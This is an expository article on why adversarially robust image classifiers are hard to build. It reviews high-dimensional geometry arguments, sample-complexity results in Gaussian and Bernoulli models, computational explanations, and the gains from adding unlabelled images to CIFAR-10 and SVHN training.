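# Why adversarially robust classifiers are hard to obtain: limits of data, computation and model size

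## Robust classification and the rival explanations of its difficulty, up to 2018

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Modern classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples, and they make few mistakes on familiar kinds of photographs. But for most images that an ordinary network labels correctly, a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, leads the network to a wrong label. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Battista Biggio, Christian Szegedy and their colleagues demonstrated the effect in two 2013 papers, as Shafahi, Huang and colleagues recount in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018). New attacks then quickly defeated most of the defences that researchers proposed. In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues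 defeated several defences from a single conference. These repeated failures raised the question of whether a robust classifier can exist at all and, if it can, what makes one hard to find.

### Terms, datasets and methods

Whether a classifier is robust depends on the perturbation set, which is the set of changes an attacker may make to an input. This set usually contains every change up to a fixed size, the radius $\varepsilon$, in some norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm measures the largest change to any single pixel value, and the $\ell_2$ norm measures the Euclidean length of the whole change.

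Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes it a point in 3,072 dimensions. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may usually change each one by at most 8. This is a radius of 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, put the larger benchmark, ImageNet, at about 14 million images with some 200,000 values each, though most experiments use a part of it with 1,000 classes.

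For a classifier $h$ and a random image $x$ with true label $y$, the robust error is

$$R_\varepsilon(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)}\big[\text{there is a } z \text{ with } \|z\|\le\varepsilon \text{ and } h(x+z)\neq y\big].$$

This is the share of examples that the classifier gets wrong under some allowed perturbation. Robust accuracy is one minus this share. At $\varepsilon=0$, robust error equals ordinary error. It is never lower than ordinary error, because the attacker may leave the image unchanged. Some authors compare $h(x+z)$ with the true label of the perturbed image instead of with $y$. The two definitions agree as long as the perturbations are too small to change what the image shows.

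*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing a network's robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general. Researchers therefore attack each test image and count how many predictions remain correct. This gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might have succeeded where theirs failed. To reduce the overestimate, the field settled on AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, and on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses it, but figures from 2018 predate both.

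The standard way to obtain some robustness is adversarial training, which means training on the worst perturbation found for each training example. With $\theta$ for the network's parameters and $\ell$ for the loss, a smooth measure of how wrong a prediction is, the trainer tries to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;\,x_i+z,\,y_i).$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause, and the trainer tries to minimize it. Aleksander Mądry and colleagues introduced a version in which the trainer approximates this maximum by projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back inside the radius if it has left. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, counted this method and its variants among the few heuristic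 defences that attackers had not yet broken.

Theorists study an idealised form, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM). It chooses, from a class $\mathcal H$ of classifiers, the one with the lowest robust error on the training set:

$$\hat h=\arg\min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|z\|\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbf 1\{h(x_i+z)\neq y_i\}.$$

RERM assumes that both the minimum and the maximum can be solved exactly, however much computing time that takes. The robust generalisation gap is the robust error on test data minus the robust error on training data, and it measures how well the result carries over to new images. Sample complexity is the number of training examples a learner needs to reach a given error with high probability.

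### The argument that no robust classifier exists

The most pessimistic account comes from high-dimensional geometry. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input, and the smallest such $L$ is its Lipschitz constant. A distribution on $d$-dimensional space satisfies isoperimetry with constant $c$, in the form that Bubeck and Sellke use, if every bounded $L$-Lipschitz function $f$ and every $t\ge 0$ obey

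$$\Pr\big[\,|f(x)-\mathbb E f|\ge t\,\big]\ \le\ 2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2cL^2}\Big).$$

A smooth function of a random point is therefore almost constant, and it varies less as the dimension grows. A Gaussian distribution satisfies the inequality with $c=1$ when it is scaled so that its points have length about 1. Uniform distributions on spheres and suitably scaled cubes satisfy it too.

Now take any classifier whose mistakes form a set $E$ of probability $\alpha>0$, and let $f(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest point of $E$. This function is 1-Lipschitz, since moving $x$ a little cannot change its distance to $E$ by more than the length of the move. Let $m$ be the average of $f$. On $E$ itself the distance is zero, which is $m$ below the average, so the inequality with $t=m$ gives $\alpha\le 2e^{-dm^2/2c}$, or

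$$m\ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2c\,\ln(2/\alpha)}{d}}.$$

The average point therefore lies within a distance of order $1/\sqrt d$ of a mistake, whatever the shape of $E$ and the kind of classifier. Applying the inequality again shows that hardly any point lies much further away than the average. With the dimension of CIFAR-10, $c=1$ and an ordinary error of 1%, the average distance is below 0.06, for points of length about 1. Cutting the error to one in a million raises this bound only to about 0.10. An attacker with a slightly larger radius succeeds almost everywhere, unless the classifier makes no mistakes.

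Several groups published versions of this argument in 2018. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved it for points on a sphere and then observed it in an experiment. They trained a network on 50 million points to distinguish points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a concentric sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. The network made no mistakes on 20 million new points. Yet searches along the inner sphere from random starting points found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

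Shafahi and colleagues applied the same geometry to the classes instead of the misclassified points. If a classifier assigns a label to no more than half of the sphere, nearly every point of that class is either misclassified or close to the boundary, provided the class is not too densely packed. This result also applies to perfect classifiers. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that images come from a smooth generative model, a function that turns random Gaussian vectors into pictures. When those vectors have many dimensions, small changes to the images are enough to fool any classifier.

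### Why that view weakened

Human vision is the obvious counterexample. People sometimes misread photographs, so their error is not zero, yet small perturbations seem not to mislead them (though later experiments did find perturbed images that people also misread). Fawzi and colleagues concluded that if human vision really is robust, natural images do not come from the kind of smooth, high-dimensional generative model they had assumed.

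The assumption is the weak point. In the theorems of Shafahi and colleagues, the probability that an example is safe is at most a tiny exponential term multiplied by the peak density of its class. Neighbouring pixels in real images are similar, which confines a class to a small part of the space and can make its peak density so large that the theorems guarantee nothing. For data in a cube and the per-pixel norm, the guarantee is weak even without this problem.

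They also showed that higher dimension does not by itself make classifiers easier to fool. MNIST is a dataset of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels. Replacing each pixel with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels multiplies the dimension by $b^2$. Both the $\ell_2$ norm of the images and the $\ell_2$ perturbation that suffices to fool every possible classifier grow by a factor of $b$, so the enlarged digits are no easier to attack. They concluded that the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable is "ill-posed" until the data distribution, the norm and the strength of the attacker are known.

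Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) formalized this escape in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*. If a classifier has robust error at most $\delta$ at radius $\varepsilon$ in $n$ dimensions, then at least one class must have all but $\delta$ of its probability in a region of volume at most $Ce^{-n\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the volume that the classifier assigns to that class. Conversely, if the classes concentrate on regions that stay $2\varepsilon$ apart, up to a small overlap, a robust classifier exists. The proof gives no general method for finding it.

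Researchers have tried to measure whether real images are concentrated enough to make high robust error unavoidable. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, used a general form of the impossibility argument. If a classifier has ordinary error $\alpha$, its robust error is at least the smallest probability that the $\varepsilon$-neighbourhood of a set of probability $\alpha$ can have. They searched datasets for sets with small neighbourhoods. On CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, their best set covered about 6% of the images and its neighbourhood covered 18%. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces and found a set covering 5.2% whose neighbourhood covers only 6.3%, so concentration alone would permit a robust accuracy of about 93.7%. On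 synthetic Gaussian data in 784 dimensions, by contrast, a set of about 5% grew to 26% when the attacker could move each coordinate by one standard deviation.

This estimate is generous, because the half-space ignores the labels. It corresponds to a classifier that is wrong throughout one region of the data and right everywhere else, and Prescott and colleagues concede that such a classifier may not be learnable. Zhang and Evans therefore required the error set to contain images on which human annotators tend to disagree, since real networks tend to make mistakes on such images. For an ordinary error of 8%, the estimate then fell from 90% to about 82%, while the best model of the time reached 66%. The search is heuristic, so 82% is not a proven upper limit. Even if it were, geometry would not explain the 16 points between 66% and 82%, which make up nearly half of that model's shortfall from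 perfect robustness.

Theorists still extend the geometric argument, for instance in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025). However, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the argument as likely not enough by itself to explain adversarial examples in practice.

The most direct evidence concerns the distance between classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, computed the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The smallest distances they found were these:

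| Dataset | Test image to training image | Training image to training image | Usual radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

The figures for SVHN and Restricted ImageNet leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. Every distance listed is more than twice the radius, and the smallest distance for CIFAR-10 is almost seven times the radius.

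If any two points of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be robust to any change smaller than $r$ by giving each input the class of the nearest member of any class. After an attacker moves a point by less than $r$, its own class is still less than $r$ away and every other class is more than $r$ away, so the label stays correct. The impossibility argument can therefore fail even in high dimension, because this classifier makes no errors and so has no error set for points to be near.

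Separation shows that a robust rule exists for the sampled images, but not that anyone can learn one. Learning one requires knowing the full extent of each class, including images that nobody has collected, and Yang and colleagues say that samples cannot settle what the underlying distribution looks like. A new cat picture may be just as far from every cat in the training set as it is from every dog. In their own experiments on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network reached a robust accuracy of about 93% on training images and 43.5% on test images, a robust generalisation gap of about 50 points.

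### The explanations that remain

In May 2018 the best defence on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy below 50%, while ordinary accuracy was above 95%. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four mutually exclusive possible explanations for this gap: no robust classifier exists; one exists, but identifying it takes too much training data; the data suffice, but the computation is intractable; or researchers have not found the right algorithm yet.

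A follow-up paper later in 2018, for which Yin Tat Lee joined the three, added a fifth possibility, in which robust classifiers exist but are too slow to run even once found. This differs from the third reason, in which a fast robust classifier exists but is hard to find during training. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, made the list of five explicit and constructed tasks that fit the fifth case.

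A toy task illustrates the differences. As in the follow-up paper, the first bit of every input gives the label. Let an input consist of the label $y$ (0 or 1), a random number $r$, and one more bit $b$, which equals $y$ if a mask bit $m(r)$ is 0 and the opposite of $y$ if the mask bit is 1. An ordinary classifier reads the first bit and is always right. The attacker may flip only the first bit, so a robust classifier has to recover $y$ from $r$ and $b$, which requires the mask. How hard this is depends on where the mask comes from.

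| Explanation | Source of the mask | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No robust classifier exists | A fresh coin toss for each example | Nothing but the first bit carries the label, so robust error is at least one half |
| Too much data | A hidden table with a million random entries | Each example reveals one entry, so learning takes about a million examples or more |
| Learning is infeasible | A cipher with a secret 256-bit key | A few hundred examples single out the key, but no known method finds it in feasible time; anyone who has the key classifies at once |
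| Robust classifiers are too slow | A published function that takes far too long to compute on typical inputs | There is nothing to learn, but nobody can run the rule |
| Right algorithm not found | The mask is always 0 | The last bit is a second copy of the label, and the learner relied on the wrong copy |

Bubeck and colleagues favoured the computational explanation and built an artificial task to show that it is possible. Against the data explanation they offered a theorem about RERM. Suppose that a finite set $\mathcal F$ of classifiers contains, for every task under consideration, one with robust error at most $\delta$. Then RERM over $\mathcal F$ reaches robust error $\delta+\delta'$ from a number of examples of order

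$$\frac{\delta+\delta'}{\delta'^2}\,\log|\mathcal F| .$$

The number of examples required grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so $2^d$ candidates require about $d$ examples. A version of the theorem for infinite families covers images if a generative network of moderate size can approximate each class. In the toy task, the cipher has $2^{256}$ possible keys and requires a few hundred examples, whereas a table with $N$ random entries has $2^N$ possible fillings and requires about $N$. A lack of data could therefore still explain the difficulty where the family of plausible rules is vast. The theorem also does not bound RERM's running time, and in the worst case RERM has to try the candidates one by one.

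## The extra samples needed in a Gaussian model, and unlabelled images as a substitute, 2018–2019

The argument that robust classifiers need more data began with overfitting. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, adversarially trained a standard image network on CIFAR-10. The network classified almost all of its training images correctly even under attack, but its robust accuracy on test images was 47%, about 50 points lower. Its ordinary test accuracy was about 87%, so the failure to generalize was mainly in robustness. On MNIST, the same procedure gave a robust accuracy of around 90%, with little difference between training and test images.

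A network that fits its training images robustly but fails on new ones may have been trained on too few. To find out how many more are needed, Schmidt and colleagues studied two artificial data distributions that are simple enough to analyse exactly.

### One sample for accuracy, many for robustness

In the first of these, the Gaussian model, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the image is

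$$x = y\mu + \sigma g,$$

where $g$ is standard Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions. The mean vector $\mu$ is unknown and has length $\sqrt d$, so a typical coordinate of it has size about 1. One can think of $\mu$ as a faint template: images of one class contain the template, images of the other contain its negative, and noise of size $\sigma$ per pixel covers both.

A linear classifier with weights $w$ predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. Let $a$ be the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $\mu$, and let $Q(t)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds $t$. The score $y\,w\cdot x$ has mean $a\sqrt d\,\|w\|$ and standard deviation $\sigma\|w\|$, so the ordinary error is

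$$Q\!\left(\frac{a\sqrt d}{\sigma}\right).$$

An attacker who may change every coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ pushes each one in the harmful direction. This lowers the score by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, which is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,\|w\|$. The robust error is therefore at most

$$Q\!\left(\frac{(a-\varepsilon)\sqrt d}{\sigma}\right).$$

*Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) gives the formulas for ordinary and robust accuracy. Ordinary accuracy only requires $a$ to exceed a small multiple of $\sigma/\sqrt d$, while robust accuracy requires it to exceed roughly $\varepsilon$, however large $d$ is.

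The learner of Schmidt and colleagues averages its samples, after flipping the sign of those with label $-1$:

$$\hat w=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,g' ,$$

with $g'$ again standard Gaussian. The template has length $\sqrt d$, the leftover noise has length about $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}$, and in high dimension the two are nearly perpendicular. Hence

$$a\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/n}} .$$

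They set $\sigma=c\,d^{1/4}$ for a small constant $c$. With a single sample, $a$ is about $1/\sigma$, and the ordinary error is about $Q(\sqrt d/\sigma^2)=Q(1/c^2)$. This does not depend on the dimension, and a small enough $c$ brings it below 1%. But $1/\sigma$ shrinks as $d$ grows and eventually falls below any fixed $\varepsilon$. Raising $a$ above $\varepsilon$ takes

$$n>\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{1-\varepsilon^2}$$

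samples, which is of order $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$. A single sample points only slightly towards $\mu$. That is enough for ordinary accuracy because the slight agreement adds up over all the coordinates, but the attacker's small changes add up over the same coordinates.

A CIFAR-10 image has $d=3{,}072$, so $\sqrt d$ is about 55. Take $\sigma=5$, a template whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, and an attacker who can move each pixel by half of that, $\varepsilon=0.5$. The formulas, with the exact sum of absolute weights in place of its upper limit, give these typical values:

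| Samples averaged | Cosine $a$ | Ordinary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.5% | 99% |
| 5 | 0.41 | under 0.001% | 46% |
| 10 | 0.53 | under 0.001% | 7% |
| 16 | 0.62 | under 0.001% | 0.8% |
| 55 | 0.83 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |

A classifier trained on one sample labels more than 98% of images correctly, but an attacker can fool it on nearly all of them. Training on about 16 samples brings the robust error below 1%. With $c$ and $\varepsilon$ fixed, reaching the same robust error on images with 200,000 values would take about eight times as many samples.

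The theorem in the paper has much looser constants. It guarantees a robust error of at most 1% from $64\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ samples, which is about 222 at $\varepsilon=1/4$, and only for $\sigma$ up to $d^{1/4}/32$, or 0.23 here. It describes how fast the number of samples grows and should not be used to estimate how many images are needed.

### Why a cleverer learner does not escape

Averaging is a crude method, but Schmidt and colleagues proved that nothing else does better by more than a logarithmic factor. Suppose that $\mu$ itself is random, with independent standard Gaussian coordinates, so that its length is close to $\sqrt d$. After $n$ samples, Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian distribution for $\mu$ centred at

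$$m=\frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,\bar z ,$$

where $\bar z$ is the sign-corrected sample average. Anyone who has seen only the samples should therefore expect a new image of class $y$ to follow a Gaussian centred at $y\,m$, with the same spread for both classes.

Suppose that no coordinate of $m$ is larger than $\varepsilon$ in absolute value. The attacker can then subtract $m$ from every image of class $+1$ and add it to every image of class $-1$. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so every classifier has an expected error of one half.

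It remains to check when $m$ is small enough. Each of its coordinates is Gaussian with variance $n/(\sigma^2+n)$, and the largest of $d$ such coordinates is about $\sqrt{2\ln d}$ standard deviations from zero. With some slack in the constants, the result is that

$$n\le\frac{\varepsilon^2\sigma^2}{8\ln d}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\text{expected robust error}\ \ge\ \frac12\Big(1-\frac1d\Big).$$

Since $\sigma^2$ is proportional to $\sqrt d$, this matches the averaging learner up to the factor $\ln d$. The argument holds for any type of classifier and any amount of computing power. It uses one perturbation per class, which works on every image of that class and against every learner. Real adversarial examples are somewhat similar, since one made for a particular network often fools others.

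For an image the size of those in CIFAR-10, the logarithm makes the lower bound trivial. $8\ln d$ is about 64, so with $\sigma=5$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$ the theorem only rules out learning from fewer than 0.1 samples. With the same $\varepsilon$ and $c$, $d$ must reach about a million before the theorem rules out learning from one sample. The theorem proves that the number of samples required grows almost as fast as $\sqrt d$, but it does not prove that the 16 samples in the example are necessary.

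Carmon and colleagues refined the bounds to cover tasks in which ordinary learning is itself expensive. They set $\sigma=(n_0d)^{1/4}$, where $n_0$ is roughly the number of samples needed for an ordinary error below one third. After $n$ samples, the ordinary error of the averaging learner is then about

$$Q\!\left(\Big(\frac{n_0}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{n_0}{d}}\Big)^{-1/2}\right),$$

and $4\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0d}$ samples bring the robust error below one in a thousand, provided that $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is large enough. Below $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}/(8\ln d)$ samples, no learner does noticeably better than guessing.

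Robust learning thus needs on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many samples as ordinary learning, a factor that shrinks as the ordinary task gets harder. In this model $\varepsilon$ is at most one half, so the factor exceeds 1 only if $n_0$ is below $d/16$, or 192 samples for images of CIFAR-10's size. Real CIFAR-10 needs more than that. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) trained classifiers on as few as 500 of its images, and their error reached 48%. The comparison is rough, since CIFAR-10 has ten classes and its images are not Gaussian. Still, the model supports the claim that a data gap can exist better than the claim that this kind of gap explains the results on CIFAR-10.

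Schmidt and colleagues pointed out two other reasons the theorem might not apply to real images. The noise could be much smaller than the theorem assumes, or a learner could have built-in knowledge that favours the right $\mu$, since the theorem only covers learners that must cope with most possible values of $\mu$. Convolutional networks already have some such knowledge because they treat all parts of an image alike.

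### Black-and-white pixels

The gap disappears in the second distribution, the Bernoulli model. Every pixel is $-1$ or $+1$. One class is represented by a hidden pattern of such pixels, and the other by the negative of that pattern. Each pixel of an image independently matches its class's pattern with probability $\tfrac12+\tau$. One sample again gives an ordinary error of at most 1% if $\tau$ is at least of order $d^{-1/4}$. For $d=3{,}072$, a match in about two pixels out of three is enough.

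Linear classifiers face the same difficulty as before. When the perturbation radius $\varepsilon$ is below $3\tau$, they need on the order of $\varepsilon^2 d/\log d$ samples, or about $\sqrt d/\log d$ when $\varepsilon$ is comparable to $\tau$. Beyond $3\tau$, every linear classifier has a robust error of at least one sixth, regardless of the amount of training data.

But the learner can first round every pixel to the nearer of $-1$ and $+1$. This undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one sample suffices for robustness too. Nothing similar works in the Gaussian model, where pixels can take any value and a perturbed pixel can't be told apart from an unperturbed one. The two distributions are equally easy to learn in the ordinary sense, but robustness takes about $\sqrt d$ times as many samples in the Gaussian model.

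Because MNIST digits are nearly black and white, Schmidt and colleagues tested thresholding on them by replacing the network's first layer with two fixed thresholding filters. The network then needed significantly fewer training images to reach a given robust accuracy. At a radius of 0.1, it came close to the best published robustness with no other change to the architecture or training. On CIFAR-10, whose pixels take intermediate values, thresholding made no significant difference. This suggests that the early successes of defences on MNIST were due in large part to the dataset.

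### What happens when the training set grows

To measure directly how much data robustness requires, Schmidt and colleagues trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Each larger subset contained the smaller ones and kept the classes balanced. For each subset size and test radius, they kept the best result over several training radii and network sizes. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy took significantly more images under attack than without one. The difference was clearest on SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. Ordinary accuracy on that dataset levelled off well before robust accuracy did.

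They published these results as curves. The 2019 papers give comparable figures for networks trained with correct labels throughout:

| Dataset and $\ell_\infty$ radius | Training images | Robust accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 4,000 | 32.5% | Uesato and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 36,000 | 55.5% | Uesato and colleagues |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 1,000 | 66.0% | Uesato and colleagues |
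| SVHN, 0.01 | 61,000 | 86.2% | Uesato and colleagues |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 73,000 | 75.3% | Carmon and colleagues |
| SVHN, 4/255 | 604,000 | 86.4% | Carmon and colleagues |

More data plainly helps. But in the last pair the ordinary error of the same networks fell from 5.3% to 2.5%, while the robust error fell from 24.7% to 13.6%. Eight times as many images roughly halved both errors, and the robust error stayed about five times as large as the ordinary one. (The additional SVHN images are also easier than the core set, so this is not quite a test of more of the same data.)

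### Counting the candidates

Bubeck and colleagues knew of the Gaussian result but still argued against the view that a lack of data explains why robust classifiers are hard to obtain. Their theorem on RERM has a short proof, which is simplest when one candidate in the finite set $\mathcal F$ is perfectly robust.

Call a candidate bad if its robust error exceeds $\delta'$. The chance that a bad candidate survives $n$ random examples without a single robust mistake is at most $(1-\delta')^n\le e^{-\delta' n}$. By the union bound, the chance that any bad candidate survives is at most the sum of the individual chances, $|\mathcal F|\,e^{-\delta' n}$. This is at most one third once

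$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(3|\mathcal F|)}{\delta'} .$$

RERM returns a candidate with no robust mistakes on the training set, so it then returns a good one with probability at least two thirds. With $2^{3072}$ candidates, reaching a robust error of 10% takes about 21,000 examples, and reaching 1% takes about 213,000.

If even the best candidate has some robust error $\delta$, a single mistake no longer rules out a classifier, so the learner has to compare error rates. The proof then replaces the survival argument with a Chernoff bound, which limits how far an average is likely to be from its expected value. With probability at least two thirds, every candidate's measured robust error differs from its true value $p$ by at most order $\sqrt{p\,\ln|\mathcal F|/n}$. Requiring this gap to be smaller than about $\delta'/2$ gives the general formula, with $(\delta+\delta')/\delta'^2$ in place of $1/\delta'$.

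Real families of distributions are usually infinite, so Bubeck and colleagues replaced the count with a covering number, the size of the smallest finite collection such that every distribution in the family lies near a member of it. They could define "near" loosely, allowing a small share of the probability to change arbitrarily and the rest to move a small distance. The first change adds at most that share to the robust error, and the second reduces the radius of robustness by only that distance. A classifier that is robust for one distribution is therefore almost as robust for its neighbours.

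They then applied this to images from a generative network. If such a network with $m$ weights of size at most $B$, in $\ell$ layers of at most $d$ units, can approximate each class, the logarithm of the covering number is at most of order

$$m\,\ell\,\log(dB/\delta),$$

where $\delta$ is the accuracy of the covering. The number of examples thus grows about in proportion to the number of weights times the number of layers, even though the number of possible distributions is exponential in the number of weights.

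The results of Bubeck and colleagues are consistent with those of Schmidt and colleagues. Bubeck and colleagues observe that the hard case in the Gaussian model is essentially a choice among $2^d$ distributions, so their theorem guarantees a robust classifier from about $d$ samples. The Gaussian analysis shows that about $\sqrt d$ are enough and, up to a logarithm, necessary. Robust learning does need more samples than ordinary learning, but both results imply that the gap is at most polynomial in the dimension.

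The disagreement is over what counts as too much data. A polynomial factor doesn't make a task infeasible in theory, but it can be decisive for someone who has 50,000 images and can't get more. For a generative network with ten million weights in ten layers, the expression above exceeds 100 million. This is an upper limit on the number of samples needed, and the true requirement may be far smaller, but the general theorem does not show that the CIFAR-10 training set is large enough. Both analyses also assume a restricted family of distributions, and guarantees over all distributions require different tools.

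### Why the extra samples need no labels

In 2019 several groups independently found that most of the additional samples needed in the Gaussian model can be unlabelled. Carmon et al. and Uesato et al. both used self-training, in which one classifier labels new data to train another.

The learner first averages a few labelled samples, as before, and obtains a classifier that is accurate but not robust. It uses this classifier to guess a label $s_i$ for each of $N$ unlabelled images $u_i$. Then it averages again:

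$$w'=\frac{s_1u_1+\dots+s_Nu_N}{N}=\gamma\mu+\sigma\,\frac{s_1g_1+\dots+s_Ng_N}{N},$$

where $g_i$ is the noise in image $i$ and $\gamma$ is the share of correct guesses minus the share of wrong ones. Wrong guesses shorten the template but do not turn it in another direction. The second term shrinks as the number of images grows, so the final weights line up with $\mu$.

One complication is that the guesses are not independent of the noise, since noise is what causes the wrong ones. But a guess depends on the noise only along a single direction, that of the first classifier. In the other $d-1$ directions the noise is independent of the guesses and averages out as usual. The cosine is therefore about

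$$a\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/(\gamma^2N)}},$$

and the only cost of guessing is a factor of $1/\gamma^2$ in the number of images. In the numerical example above, one labelled sample gives a classifier with an error of 1.5%. Then $\gamma$ is 0.97, and about 17 unlabelled images do the work of 16 labelled ones. Even if a third of the guesses were wrong, nine times as many images would make up for it.

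Uesato and colleagues proved that one label and on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled samples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. The theorem of Carmon and colleagues starts from $n_0$ labels and requires $288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0d}$ unlabelled samples. This is 72 times the number they require when all samples are labelled, but it grows at the same rate. They also considered unlabelled data of which only a share $\alpha$ belongs to the task and the rest is pure noise. The template then shrinks by a further factor of $\alpha$, so the method still works but needs $1/\alpha^2$ times as many unlabelled samples in total.

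For real networks, Uesato and colleagues gave a more general reason to expect the same. A robust mistake requires either that the classifier is wrong on the original image or that its prediction changes somewhere within the radius. So

$$R_\varepsilon(h)\ \le\ R_0(h)+\Pr\big[\,h(x+z)\ne h(x)\text{ for some }\|z\|\le\varepsilon\,\big].$$

The second term does not involve the true label, and it is the larger of the two in adversarially trained networks. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an ordinary accuracy of 87% and a robust accuracy of 46%. Of its 54% robust error, ordinary mistakes accounted for 13 percentage points and unstable predictions for the other 41.

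Experiments with withheld labels support this. With 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and 32,000 unlabelled ones, Uesato and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when all 36,000 images were labelled and 32.5% with the 4,000 labelled images alone. In a separate test, they gave half of the added images random wrong labels, and robust accuracy fell by less than ten points. When Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from the 531,000 additional images in SVHN, robust accuracy fell only from 86.4% to 86.0%.

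### Half a million more images

Both groups then added images from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection of web search results from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most of its images fall outside the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise those classes and an eleventh for everything else. They kept the 50,000 best-scoring images for each of the ten classes and removed anything close to a CIFAR-10 test image. They labelled these 500,000 images with an ordinary classifier, then adversarially trained the final network on them and the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

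Its robust accuracy was 62.5% under the strongest attack they tried, and its ordinary accuracy was 89.7%. TRADES, the leading method without additional data, had reached 55.4% and 84.9%. Carmon and colleagues attribute the seven-point gain to the unlabelled images. Self-training without the adversarial part gave an ordinary accuracy of 96.4% but a robust accuracy of zero, so the images improved robustness only when training included that part. Standard data augmentation, which alters existing images to add variety, gave almost no improvement.

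Adding more unlabelled images brought diminishing returns. The first 100,000 gave about half the gain of 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues warn that the trend is hard to judge because the training was difficult to tune. Labels again mattered little. Training with the 500,000 unlabelled images and only 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels beat fully supervised training with all 50,000 labels.

Uesato and colleagues got a smaller benefit from the same collection, and the measured benefit depended heavily on the attack. With 200,000 additional images and a network as deep as the TRADES network, robust accuracy rose by 5.1 points under a common 20-step attack, but by only 0.8 points, from 52.6% to 53.4%, under a stronger attack called MultiTargeted. A network about three times as deep reached 56.3% under MultiTargeted. Carmon and colleagues did not use MultiTargeted, so their seven points may overstate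 the gain.

However, the unlabelled images also brought an improvement that does not depend on any attack. In randomized smoothing, a classifier votes over many noisy copies of an image, which makes it possible to certify that no small perturbation can change the outcome. For perturbations of up to 2/255, the unlabelled images raised the certified accuracy from 58.6% to 63.8%.

When Uesato and colleagues increased the number of additional images from 200,000 to 500,000, robust accuracy under the MultiTargeted attack dropped to 49.0%, below the level without any additional data. They attribute the drop to the larger share of images outside the ten classes. Carmon and colleagues also used 500,000 images but had filtered theirs with the eleventh class, which may explain the difference. On these larger sets, the networks of Uesato and colleagues had low robust accuracy even on the training images.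 Network capacity had become the limit, so they turned to deeper networks.

*Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis* (2021) compared unlabelled Tiny Images with unlabelled points generated using Gaussian noise. For the same number of points, the noise-based data did almost as well on CIFAR-10. If this held in general, the additional images would help largely by making the classifier smoother and only partly by adding information about the classes. But the comparison used two basic attacks, one of them single-step, and such attacks often overstate robustness.

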